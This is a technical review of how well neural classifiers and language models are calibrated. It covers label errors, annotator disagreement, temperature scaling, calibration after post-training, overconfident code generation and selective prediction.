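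In CIFAR-10, the most common human answer differs from the recorded label on about 80 test images (0.8%). Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 that made 495 mistakes, 315 of them with a confidence of at least 0.99. If all 80 label errors were among the 315, 235 confident mistakes would remain, more than twice the 96 that a calibrated network could make at that confidence. They would also be more than half of the remaining 415 mistakes, so the median confidence of the mistakes would stay above 0.99.

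This argument fails for the most accurate CIFAR-10 classifiers. The predictions of the best one Haolin Guo tested differed from the recorded labels on only 0.8% of the images, so label errors could account for much of its confidence on those images. In one test of a group of accurate classifiers, there were only 13 images on which every classifier's prediction differed from the label, and 7 of those labels were wrong.

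### What re-labelling does to the mistakes

Several studies have re-examined the mistakes of ImageNet classifiers. They report counts and accuracies, but the median confidence before and after re-labelling is hard to find.

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every apparent mistake that a large vision transformer made on 20,000 ImageNet images. The labels already allowed several right answers per image. A panel of five experts examined 676 apparent mistakes and judged 378 to be real, even though it decided unclear cases in the network's favour. In the other 298, the prediction was right, the image was unclear or the label was faulty. The panel called about 40% of the 378 real mistakes major, meaning that a person who knew the class definitions would find them obviously wrong.

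Mistakes that many classifiers share are especially likely to come from wrong labels. Haolin Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Another 26% had a correct label but showed objects from several classes. Among the mistakes of a single ResNet-50, 28% had a wrong label. A low average probability for the recorded label was nearly as good a sign of a label error as failure by all 66 classifiers. Among the same number of images with the lowest averages, 58% had a wrong label.

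Confidence helps to find label errors. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) flag a label as wrong when two recalibrated networks both predict a class other than the label with high confidence. They report that raising the confidence threshold consistently increased the share of flagged labels that were wrong.

Re-labelling can add mistakes as well as remove them. EVA-02, a vision transformer, had an accuracy of 91.33% by the original labels and 91.38% by those of Volkov and colleagues, on the 48,114 images that show at least one ImageNet class. The published figures imply that at least about 1,400 of its roughly 4,170 recorded mistakes were right by the new labels. Since its accuracy hardly changed, nearly as many answers that had counted as right must have become mistakes. On those images, EVA-02 had given the same wrong answer as the original label.

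Northcutt and colleagues also found this on the ImageNet images whose labels they could correct. NASNet, a large network, ranked first of 34 by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. They suggest that larger networks learn the labellers' systematic errors better. A ResNet-50 flagged the images and proposed the alternative labels, which favours networks that resemble it and may have exaggerated the effect.

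### Several human labels per image

For some images, correcting the label doesn't settle the question because people disagree about what the image shows. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) measured this disagreement for the CIFAR-10 test images, which are only 32 pixels wide. In the study, 2,571 people each sorted 200 images into the ten classes, with occasional obvious images to check their attention. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 answers, about 51 per image.

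When several people label each image, calibration can be measured against the majority's answer or against the answer of one randomly chosen person. Suppose that 70% of people see a cat in a certain kind of photograph and 30% see a dog. If the recorded label is the majority's answer, a network that always answers "cat" is always right, so the calibrated confidence is 1. If the label is one randomly chosen person's answer, "cat" is right 70% of the time, so the calibrated confidence is 0.7. A network with a confidence of 0.98 is almost perfectly calibrated to the majority's labels, but overconfident by 0.28 relative to individual people's answers.

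The better target depends on the use. A classifier that predicts how people will describe a picture should match their answers. For a skin lesion, a biopsy may show what the doctors couldn't see. If nine out of ten doctors call a malignant mole harmless, a classifier calibrated to their answers would give "harmless" a probability of about 0.9.

Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on the human answers, using the share of people who chose each class as the target instead of a single label. On images left out of training, these networks were far less confident in their mistakes than networks trained on single labels, and only slightly less confident in their right answers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose, from 83.5% to 84.5%.

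### Temperature scaling tested against human answers

Two preprints from 2026 test whether recalibrating a classifier with one label per example also gives good probabilities for people's answers. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, used CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. One part of ChaosNLI comes from the SNLI dataset and another from MNLI.

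Dogah fitted two temperatures for each network. One minimised the NLL on separate validation data with single labels. The other minimised the Brier score against people's answers on half of the test data. Here the Brier score is the squared difference between the network's probability and the share of people who chose the class, added up over all classes. Dogah then compared the two temperatures on the other half of the test data. The table shows how much worse the Brier score was with the single-label temperature, averaged over three runs:

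| Data | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (ResNet-18, 50, 101) | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| ChaosNLI, SNLI part (DistilBERT, BERT-base, BERT-large) | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| ChaosNLI, MNLI part (same three models) | 0.134 | 0.119 | 0.074 |

The gap was positive in all nine cases, whether we used a temperature or isotonic regression. This is expected, because one temperature was chosen to do well on the score used in the comparison. The size of the gap is more informative than its sign, averaging 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language. The temperature fitted to people's answers was roughly 1.3 times the single-label temperature for images, but 2.2 to 3.5 times for language.

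Dogah concludes that the gap grows with model size on CIFAR-10H and the SNLI part, and calls the reversed order on the MNLI part inconclusive because accuracy there was only 50% to 53%. The evidence for growth is weak. The increase on CIFAR-10H is about 0.001, as large as the standard deviation between runs for ResNet-50. On the SNLI part, the step from BERT-base to BERT-large is smaller than BERT-large's standard deviation of 0.007. BERT-large was also the least accurate model there, at 53.4%, compared with 74.8% for DistilBERT. If low accuracy makes the MNLI results inconclusive, it should cast doubt on the SNLI result too.

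Part of the language gap probably comes from the validation data rather than from single labels. Even against the majority's labels, DistilBERT's ECE on the MNLI part was 24.1% with the single-label temperature, compared with 4.1% with the other temperature. A temperature that fits the majority's labels so badly on the test data must have come from data unlike the test data.

### Recalibrating to annotators' answers

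In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem for ChaosNLI by fitting every correction on the same half of the data and testing on the other. They begin with an artificial example of three clusters of points. Annotators agree on two but split 70 to 30 on the middle one, where the majority's label is always the same. Temperature scaling on the majority's labels gave a temperature of 0.62, which raised the network's confidence. The ECE against the majority's labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but the ECE against randomly drawn annotators' answers rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

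The error arises because no label in the middle cluster contradicts the majority, so higher confidence always lowers the loss there. Tao and colleagues therefore replace the majority's label with the annotators' answers. If π_k is the share of annotators who chose class k and p_k is the network's probability after applying a temperature, the loss for one example is

loss = −Σ π_k log p_k

The loss, like the ordinary NLL, is lowest when the probabilities match the target, which is now π. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, the best temperature rose from 2.03 to 3.18.

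The method also works with one randomly chosen annotator's answer per image. A single answer is a poor estimate of how annotators split on that image, but the expected loss against it equals the loss above, and the sampling errors largely cancel over thousands of images.

Tao and colleagues also propose a version for people who have only the majority's labels. It applies label smoothing to the targets and sets the amount from the network's average shortfall. If the network gives the recorded class 0.95 on average, the method spreads 0.05 evenly over all the classes. The table shows the ECE against annotators' answers, in %:

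| Data and network | No correction | Majority's labels | All annotators' answers | One answer each | Smoothed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.97 | 4.29 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10H, vision transformer | 4.99 | 4.48 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 2.37 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.79 | 10.55 | 3.22 | 2.82 | 4.16 |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 35.97 | 11.63 | 3.45 | 3.20 | 2.65 |
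| Skin lesions (ISIC 2019), EfficientNet-B4 | 25.87 | 18.72 | 9.76 | 10.09 | 9.34 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2019), vision transformer | 21.28 | 17.04 | 7.10 | 7.47 | 15.49 |
| Skin lesions (DermaMNIST), ResNet-18 | 34.56 | 22.25 | 5.13 | 5.07 | 5.05 |
| Skin lesions (DermaMNIST), vision transformer | 37.55 | 24.65 | 3.29 | 3.28 | 7.36 |

Penalised matrix scaling is more flexible than temperature scaling, but it did slightly worse when both were fitted to the majority's labels, leaving the CIFAR-10H ResNet-50 with an ECE of 4.46%. When matrix scaling was fitted to all the annotators' answers instead, the ECE was 1.25%.

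The skin lesion results are weaker evidence because the annotators were simulated. The researchers generated the annotators' answers from assumed rates at which doctors confuse one condition with another, so all images of the same condition were equally ambiguous. The smoothing version also relies on the network's shortfall being similar to the annotators' disagreement. The two weren't similar for the vision transformer on ISIC 2019, and the chosen temperature was 3.98 instead of 2.68.

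The two preprints agree closely on images. Using annotators' answers improved the Brier score by 0.002 for Tao's ResNet-50 and 0.004 for the vision transformer, similar to Dogah's gaps. The ECE falls by about two-thirds or more, but the Brier score hardly changes because most CIFAR-10 images are unambiguous. On ChaosNLI, Tao's improvements were 0.017 and 0.020, well below Dogah's 0.045 to 0.134. The models differ, but the discrepancy fits the suspicion that unsuitable validation data inflated Dogah's language gaps.

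### Checking a set of confident mistakes

Anyone who reports high confidence on mistakes should first look at the mistakes. If there are a few hundred, one person can view them all in an afternoon, starting with the most confident, and will often spot obvious label errors and images that show two classes.

But that person already knows the network's answer and may find it persuasive. Northcutt's workers saw the predicted class as one of the options, and Vasudevan's panel saw both the prediction and its softmax score. Volkov and colleagues warn that the model suggestions in their labelling tool may have influenced the annotators. In a fairer check, several people label the images without seeing the prediction, its confidence or the recorded label, and they can choose several classes, none or "unclear".

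The check should include a random sample of answers recorded as right. If people re-label only the mistakes, corrections can only remove mistakes, whereas in the EVA-02 figures they also add some. Mixing in right answers also keeps annotators from assuming that every image is a problem case.

Control images with known labels help to measure annotators' own errors. When Haolin Guo had one person label images blind, that person missed 4 of 14 wrong labels on the control images but never rejected a correct one. Language models are not yet a safe substitute for a human annotator. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong, two models acting together found only one of the 14 label errors that the same person found.

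The report should then give the number of mistakes and their median confidence under both the original and the new labels, with the unclear images counted both ways. In the example at the start of this section, the median would fall from 0.99 to 0.60. If the annotators missed 17 of the 60 wrong labels, about the same rate as Guo's annotator, 57 mistakes would remain. Their median would still be 0.60, but their mean would be 0.72 instead of 0.60.

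## Vision transformers, pretrained models and language models

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that a newer image network was much worse calibrated than an old one, and that deeper and wider networks had a higher calibration error. Image networks have since become far larger, but Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that many of the leading networks of their time were well calibrated.

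They mainly compared seven families of network, most of them in several sizes:

| Family | Design | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Convolutional, from 2012 | None |
| BiT | Convolutional (ResNet) | Up to 300 million labelled images |
| ResNeXt-WSL | Convolutional | Billions of hashtags on social media images |
| SimCLR | Convolutional (ResNet) | Images without labels |
| ViT | Transformer | Large labelled datasets |
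| MLP-Mixer | Neither convolutions nor a transformer | Large labelled datasets |
| CLIP | ResNet or transformer | Images with text |

A convolutional network scans an image with small filters, whereas a vision transformer (ViT) cuts it into patches and combines information from all of them in each layer. Pretraining trains a network on a large general dataset, and fine-tuning then adapts it to a particular task. All the families except CLIP had their final training on ImageNet.

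ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet. A small ViT had a test error of 19.4% and an ECE of 1.0%, and a large one had 11.8% and 1.7%. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 5.48% for a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, but they used different bins, so the comparison is rough. On 10,000 images, the large ViT would make about 1,180 mistakes, at most 170 more than expected from its confidences.

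### Size, pretraining and shifted images

Within most families, the larger networks still had a slightly higher ECE, as the two ViTs show, but they were also more accurate. Family mattered more for calibration than size did. At any given accuracy, a ViT was better calibrated than a BiT network, whatever the BiT network's size.

More pretraining data made networks more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. Minderer and colleagues pretrained the same BiT network on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, its ECE was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. Longer pretraining made calibration slightly worse. For a larger BiT network, it cut the test error from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised the ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%.

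On distorted images, the ECE generally rose with the strength of the distortion, but more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families. In most families, strong distortions harmed the calibration of larger networks less than that of smaller ones, which reverses the trend on clean images.

These results contradict the general claim that newer and more accurate networks are worse calibrated. A weaker version holds for networks of the same family on ordinary images, but it depends partly on how one measures calibration. For BiT networks after temperature scaling, as accuracy increased, the ECE rose or fell depending on the number of bins, because chance adds more to the measured ECE of less accurate networks, especially with many bins.

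Minderer and colleagues also asked whether such small differences in calibration matter for decisions. They compared two BiT networks in a setting with a fixed penalty for setting aside a doubtful image and a higher penalty for a mistake. The larger network's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, but its ECE was 0.9 points higher. The larger network had a lower total penalty unless the user set aside more than about 70% of the images.

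### Underconfident image networks

Another family in the 2021 study, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was strongly underconfident, and it was the only one trained with label smoothing. To test whether label smoothing was the cause, Minderer and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of it. Without recalibration, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on how distorted the test images were. After temperature scaling, the networks without label smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of distortion.

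Underconfidence is more common in later networks. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three older designs (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer) and three newer ones on ImageNet, and found that all three newer ones were underconfident. The newer ones were ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, and BEiT and EVA, two transformers whose pretraining included filling in hidden parts of images.

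ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, while the ViT had 81.8% and 3.8%. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was only about 77%, which implies 23 mistakes per 100 images, but it made 14. Hekler and colleagues don't report confidence on mistakes, but ConvNeXt's mean confidence on them was then below 77%, as long as it was more confident on average on its right answers. Some individual mistakes may still have had a confidence near 1.

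Temperature scaling with a temperature below 1 corrected most of the underconfidence. It reduced the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the ViT, so the newer network ended up slightly better calibrated.

The ECE of the newer networks often fell on shifted images. On ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected in the same way as the original, their ECE was 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, while the older networks' ECE was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher. Shifted images usually lower accuracy more than confidence, so a network that starts out underconfident moves towards calibration before it becomes overconfident. Minderer and colleagues had already warned that a falling ECE of this kind doesn't mean an underconfident network is better calibrated in general.

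A temperature fitted to clean images raises an underconfident network's confidence, which can then be too high on distorted images. At the two strongest levels of distortion, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points. Even after recalibration, though, the newer networks had lower ECE than the older ones on severely shifted images.

Hekler and colleagues didn't separate the possible causes of underconfidence, which include architecture, pretraining data and regularisation, but their medical experiments suggest that training matters more than architecture. They fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers, ViT and BEiT. When the researchers distorted the skin photographs, ECE and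 error rose for all four networks, including the two that had been underconfident on ImageNet.

### Image-text models before and after fine-tuning

CLIP was trained on images paired with text and can classify photographs without further training. A user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP computes how well the photograph matches each text, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The user can change the classes by changing the texts.

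Minderer and colleagues found this untuned version of CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy. Fine-tuning often worsens its calibration, according to *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025). Calibration worsened more when the training data stayed on many separate devices. Adjusting the network's own weights gave a better balance of accuracy and calibration than prompt tuning, which replaces the class texts with learned ones.

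*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that prompt tuning makes CLIP underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on new ones. The gap between the top logit and the others becomes too small on the tuning classes and too large on the new ones.

A single temperature can't correct both a fine-tuned CLIP's underconfidence on familiar classes and its overconfidence on new ones, because it moves all confidences in the same direction. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) therefore uses the original CLIP to correct the tuned model's confidence on new classes. A single ECE can also hide both errors. Suppose the tuned model gives every photograph a confidence of 0.75 and is right on 80% of those from familiar classes and 70% of those from new ones. If the two groups are equally large, the overall ECE is 0.

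### A language model as a classifier

A language model is also a softmax classifier. Its input is the text so far, and its classes are the tokens (words or parts of words) in its vocabulary. It computes a logit for every token, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. A program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In the first stage of training, the loss is the cross-entropy on the token that came next in the training text.

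Answering a multiple-choice question with a language model is an ordinary classification task, because the whole answer is one letter. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.54, B 0.27, C 0.06 and D 0.03, with the remaining 0.10 on other tokens. Dividing by 0.90, the total for the four letters, gives 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03, the same result as applying the softmax to the four letters' logits alone. The predicted class is A and the confidence is 0.60, which can be compared directly with a four-class image classifier's confidence.

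Temperature affects these numbers, as in any softmax. Mattei and Loureiro point out that users of language models usually set the temperature by hand to control how varied the text is. Confidence figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if both use the same temperature.

### Why a text's probability is not its chance of being right

For longer answers, the probability of a particular text doesn't measure how likely the answer is to be correct, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15, and "Lyon" has 0.05, the most likely text has a probability of only 0.50, although the model gives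 0.95 to texts that mean Paris.

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it also falls with length. A text of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each has a probability of 0.37, whether or not it is true. Averaging the token probabilities removes this effect but hides a low probability on a single token. For example, a sentence with five tokens at 0.99 and a wrong one-token name at 0.60 has an average of 0.925.

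The training target is another reason. A model is calibrated on next tokens if 80% of the tokens it gives a probability of 0.8 are the ones that come next. If 70% of texts on some subject repeat a myth, a well-calibrated model should give the myth a probability of 0.7 in texts on that subject.

Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measure confidence in an answer's meaning. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it:

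P(meaning) = Σ P(text), over all texts with that meaning

A language model can word the same answer in too many ways to list, so the total probability of an answer has to be estimated. One method samples 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and groups them by meaning. The largest group is the predicted answer, and its share of the 50 is the confidence. This measure still comes from the softmax outputs, which determine how often each text appears.

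### Before and after post-training

Language models are first pretrained to predict text, which produces a base model. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

Błasiok and colleagues described how a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by adjusting its probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues used this link to predict that base models would be calibrated on the meanings of their answers. Training should produce the adjustment if it is easy to learn, which requires the model to be able to estimate, before writing the first token, how likely it is to give each answer.

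One study ran more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics questions, using models from several families with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Their calibration error had no clear relation to size or accuracy, so the earlier finding that bigger networks are worse calibrated doesn't hold for these models either.

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. To find the cause, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model:

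- the base model,
- a version fine-tuned on example answers with cross-entropy,
- the same version after direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

The last version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, which covers only training with losses such as cross-entropy, but the evidence comes from one model.

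Training for reward can cause overconfidence. Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. A model that gives A with probability s earns 0.3 + 0.4s on average. This is highest at s = 1, so training pushes the probability of A from 0.7 towards 1, even though A is still right only 70% of the time. Cross-entropy would be lowest at s = 0.7.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also concludes from earlier studies that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training makes calibration worse even when accuracy improves. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis that attributed the worse calibration to instruction tuning and synthetic training data. This is a broader claim than Nakkiran's, since the instruction-tuned model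 in that study stayed fairly well calibrated until preference training.

Reasoning step by step also worsened calibration, even in base models, but it made them underconfident. On school mathematics problems, the most common final answer was nearly always right, although many sampled solutions ended in a different number. If 35 of 50 solutions agree, the model's confidence is 0.7, and if such majorities are almost always right, the model is underconfident by nearly 0.3.

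### Confident programs that fail

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, studied overconfidence in code generation, where tests can show whether an answer works. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights on three sets of Python tasks: HumanEval+ (164 tasks), MBPP+ (378) and BigCodeBench (1,140). A program counted as right if it passed the tests for its task.

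Their main measure of confidence is the average probability of the tokens in the program. They call a failing program overconfident if its score is in the high range, but they set no fixed threshold. Instead, they compare the scores of failing and passing programs:

| Tasks | Model | Programs that passed (%) | Median confidence, passing | Median confidence, failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | CodeLlama | 46.0 | 0.930 | 0.921 |
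| MBPP+ | DeepSeek-Coder | 66.1 | 0.947 | 0.940 |
| MBPP+ | OpenCoder | 71.2 | 0.927 | 0.924 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-Coder | 65.9 | 0.902 | 0.886 |
| BigCodeBench | CodeLlama | 6.5 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| BigCodeBench | DeepSeek-Coder | 20.6 | 0.917 | 0.914 |
| BigCodeBench | OpenCoder | 23.8 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.2 | 0.897 | 0.931 |

On HumanEval+, the median confidence for failing programs was between 0.943 and 0.957. In two rows of the table, failing programs had clearly higher confidence than passing ones.

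These medians measure something different from an image classifier's confidence on its mistakes, although the values look like those of an overconfident classifier. An average token probability of 0.92 does not mean that the program has a 92% chance of passing, because most tokens are easy to predict from the rules of the language and a single wrong step hardly changes the average. In one example from the paper, a program that should compare all pairs of numbers in a list compares only neighbouring ones, and it failed with about the same confidence as a correct program for the same task.

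Rathnasuriya and Yang also averaged confidence over only the least confident tenth of each program's tokens, where a wrong step might stand out. Failing programs usually scored a little lower than passing ones. On BigCodeBench, however, failing programs from CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder again scored higher.

How often the most confident programs fail depends on the model and the tasks. On MBPP+, 13 of CodeLlama's 38 most confident programs failed (34%), compared with 54% of all its programs. For OpenCoder, 11 of the top 38 failed (29%), the same as its overall rate. On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama's 285 most confident programs all failed, as did Qwen2.5-Coder's top 114. With pass rates of 6.5% and 8.2%, chance alone would almost never produce this.

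Two of the models were also available as base models. On MBPP+, instruction tuning made both more confident on failing programs, and OpenCoder's average confidence on them rose from 0.87 to 0.92. OpenCoder also became more confident on passing programs, and its AUROC hardly changed (0.52 before and 0.51 after). DeepSeek-Coder's AUROC rose from 0.44 to 0.57, so instruction tuning improved its ranking while raising its confidence on failures.

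### Recalibration and the Brier skill score

Recalibration can turn token confidence into an estimate of the chance that a program passes. Rathnasuriya and Yang used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that maps confidence to the share of programs that pass. They fitted the curve on four-fifths of the programs and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every program had been used for testing.

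They measured the result with the Brier score and also with the Brier skill score, which compares it with a very simple forecast. If a share p of the programs pass, giving every program the probability p has a Brier score of p(1 − p). The skill score is

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / (p(1 − p))

The Brier skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts only as good as the base rate p, and negative for worse ones. The made-up classifier from earlier sections had an accuracy of 0.88 and a Brier score of 0.0865. Always forecasting the base rate gives a Brier score of 0.1056, so the classifier's skill score is 0.18. Perfect recalibration would raise it to 0.20. The classifier that always gives 0.88 has a skill score of 0.

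| Tasks | Model | Brier score of the base rate | Before recalibration | After | Skill score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | CodeLlama | 0.248 | 0.459 | 0.248 | 0.001 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.225 | 0.273 | 0.223 | 0.010 |
| BigCodeBench | CodeLlama | 0.061 | 0.856 | 0.061 | 0.001 |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.076 | 0.781 | 0.075 | 0.003 |

The Brier score improves greatly, especially for CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, but nearly all of the improvement comes from correcting the average confidence. CodeLlama's mean confidence there was about 0.955, while 6.6% of its programs passed. Giving every program a confidence of 0.955 would produce a Brier score of 0.852, almost the same as the measured 0.856. Giving every program 0.066 instead would lower the score to 0.061 without using any information about individual programs.

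Recalibrated confidence can do better than the base rate only if it is higher for programs that pass than for those that fail. Recalibration can only use differences already present in the original scores, and the scores of passing and failing programs overlap almost completely. Rathnasuriya and Yang also tried isotonic regression and three other scores, including the entropy of the token probabilities. The highest skill score in any of these tests was 0.041.

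The models do contain information about their failures. In CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, the internal signals for failing programs on HumanEval+ were more spread out than those for passing ones in many of the middle and later layers. Rathnasuriya and Yang present this finding as exploratory and leave open whether larger commercial models would show the same overconfidence.

Confidence can be useful even when the skill score is near 0, particularly when few programs pass. All of CodeLlama's 285 most confident programs on BigCodeBench failed. A forecast that gave these a 0% chance of passing and the other 855 programs an 8.8% chance, their actual pass rate, would have a skill score of only 0.023, but it would correctly rule out a quarter of the programs.

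## Using confidence to find the mistakes

In selective prediction, a classifier answers only when its confidence is high enough and defers the other inputs, for example to a doctor. Chow described the idea in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. Selective prediction depends on confidence being lower for mistakes than for right answers, but the confidence values don't have to be good probabilities.

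### Coverage and risk

Two numbers describe the result of a threshold. As Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, define them, coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

coverage = answers kept / all inputs

risk = mistakes kept / answers kept

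The made-up test set of 1,000 predictions has three possible thresholds:

| Lowest confidence kept | Answers kept | Mistakes kept | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 800 | 40 | 80% | 5.0% |
| 0.80 | 900 | 70 | 90% | 7.8% |
| 0.55 | 1,000 | 120 | 100% | 12% |

Deferring the 200 least confident predictions removes 80 of the 120 mistakes, while deferring 200 at random would remove about 24. But no threshold brings the risk below 5%, because the 800 most confident predictions all have the same confidence.

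The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold. The area under this curve (AURC) is the average risk over all coverages, so lower is better. In the example, risk is 0.05 up to a coverage of 0.8, then rises to 0.078 and 0.12. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.040 + 0.006 + 0.010, or 0.056.

Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, because the mistakes have to come in eventually as coverage approaches 100%. With error rate e, the lowest possible area is

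lowest AURC = e + (1 − e) × log(1 − e)

For an error rate of 12% this is 0.0075. The excess AURC (E-AURC) subtracts this minimum and is 0.049 in the example.

Real networks usually produce smoother curves. For Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 network, the risk falls from 7.1% at full coverage to 3.1% at 90% and 0.16% at 50%.

### Choosing the threshold

One way to choose a threshold is to compare the penalties for mistakes and deferrals. Suppose a mistake has a penalty of 1 and a deferral has a penalty of 0.25. Keeping an answer that has a chance c of being right has an average penalty of 1 − c, so keeping it is better than deferring it only if c is above 0.75. This rule requires calibrated confidence. In the test set, the 100 predictions at 0.80 pass the threshold, but only 70 of them are right. Keeping them gives a total penalty of 30, while deferring them would give 25. After temperature scaling,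 their confidence is 0.71, and the rule correctly defers them.

The other way is to pick the threshold that gives the desired risk or coverage on labelled validation data. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that this requires only a good ranking of answers by confidence. The observed risk needs a safety margin, because a classifier with a true risk of 6% would make 40 or fewer mistakes on 800 answers about 13% of the time, and so appear to meet a 5% limit.

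Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 algorithm includes such a margin. The user sets a maximum risk and a small probability of exceeding it, and the algorithm finds the threshold that meets both limits with the most coverage. When Jaeger and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-100 with a maximum risk of 15%, it worked on ordinary test images but began to fail on distorted ones. The guarantee assumes that validation and test images come from the same source.

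### Temperature scaling and the ranking

Better calibration doesn't necessarily help find more mistakes. With two classes, temperature scaling keeps the predictions in the same order of confidence, because it divides every logit gap by the same number. After scaling, the 800 most confident predictions in the test set of 1,000 are the same as before, and 40 of them are still wrong.

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* states that temperature scaling never affects the ranking, but this isn't true with three or more classes. Take two inputs with the following logits:

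| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.787 | 0.576 |
| 2, 0.7, −5 | 0.785 | 0.644 |

The first input ranks above the second at T = 1 but below it at T = 2. Two other classes compete with the first input's top class, and a higher temperature raises the probability of both. The second input has one strong competing class and another whose probability is negligible at either temperature.

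The temperature therefore affects what the ranking measures. At very low temperatures, confidence ranks inputs by the gap between their top two logits, which is 2 for the first input and 1.3 for the second. At very high temperatures, it ranks them by how far the top logit is above the mean logit, which is 1.33 for the first and 2.77 for the second.

Galil and colleagues tested temperature scaling on 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. They fitted each temperature on 5,000 images and tested on the other 45,000. The AUROC rose for most of the classifiers, but it tended to fall for those with a fitted temperature above 1, which is the usual correction for overconfidence.

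Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found no such benefit. In their tests, a temperature fitted on validation data made the ranking slightly worse, and even one fitted on the test data hardly improved it. The two studies are compatible if Zhu's networks were overconfident and needed temperatures above 1, as residual networks trained on CIFAR images usually do.

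A temperature can also prevent rounding errors. Computers commonly store confidences with 32 bits, which is too few to distinguish a value extremely close to 1 from 1 itself. A gap of about 17 between the top logit and the next is enough to cause this, and all the affected answers then tie at a confidence of 1. Jaeger and colleagues found that rounding affected 82% of a vision transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. The model's AUROC was 85.9% with 32 bits and 94.9% with 64. They recommend using 64 bits or dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax.

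### Training methods that improve calibration but harm the ranking

Changing the training can affect the ranking much more than a temperature does. Zhu and colleagues trained networks with several methods known to improve calibration, including label smoothing, focal loss and mixup, which trains on blends of two images with blended labels. They confirmed that the methods improved calibration. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, mixup lowered the ECE from 4.14% to 2.97% and focal loss lowered it to 1.60%. The AUROC (in %, averaged over three runs) fell in every case:

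| Network, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | Mixup | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 90.8 | 86.9 | 81.9 | 90.7 |
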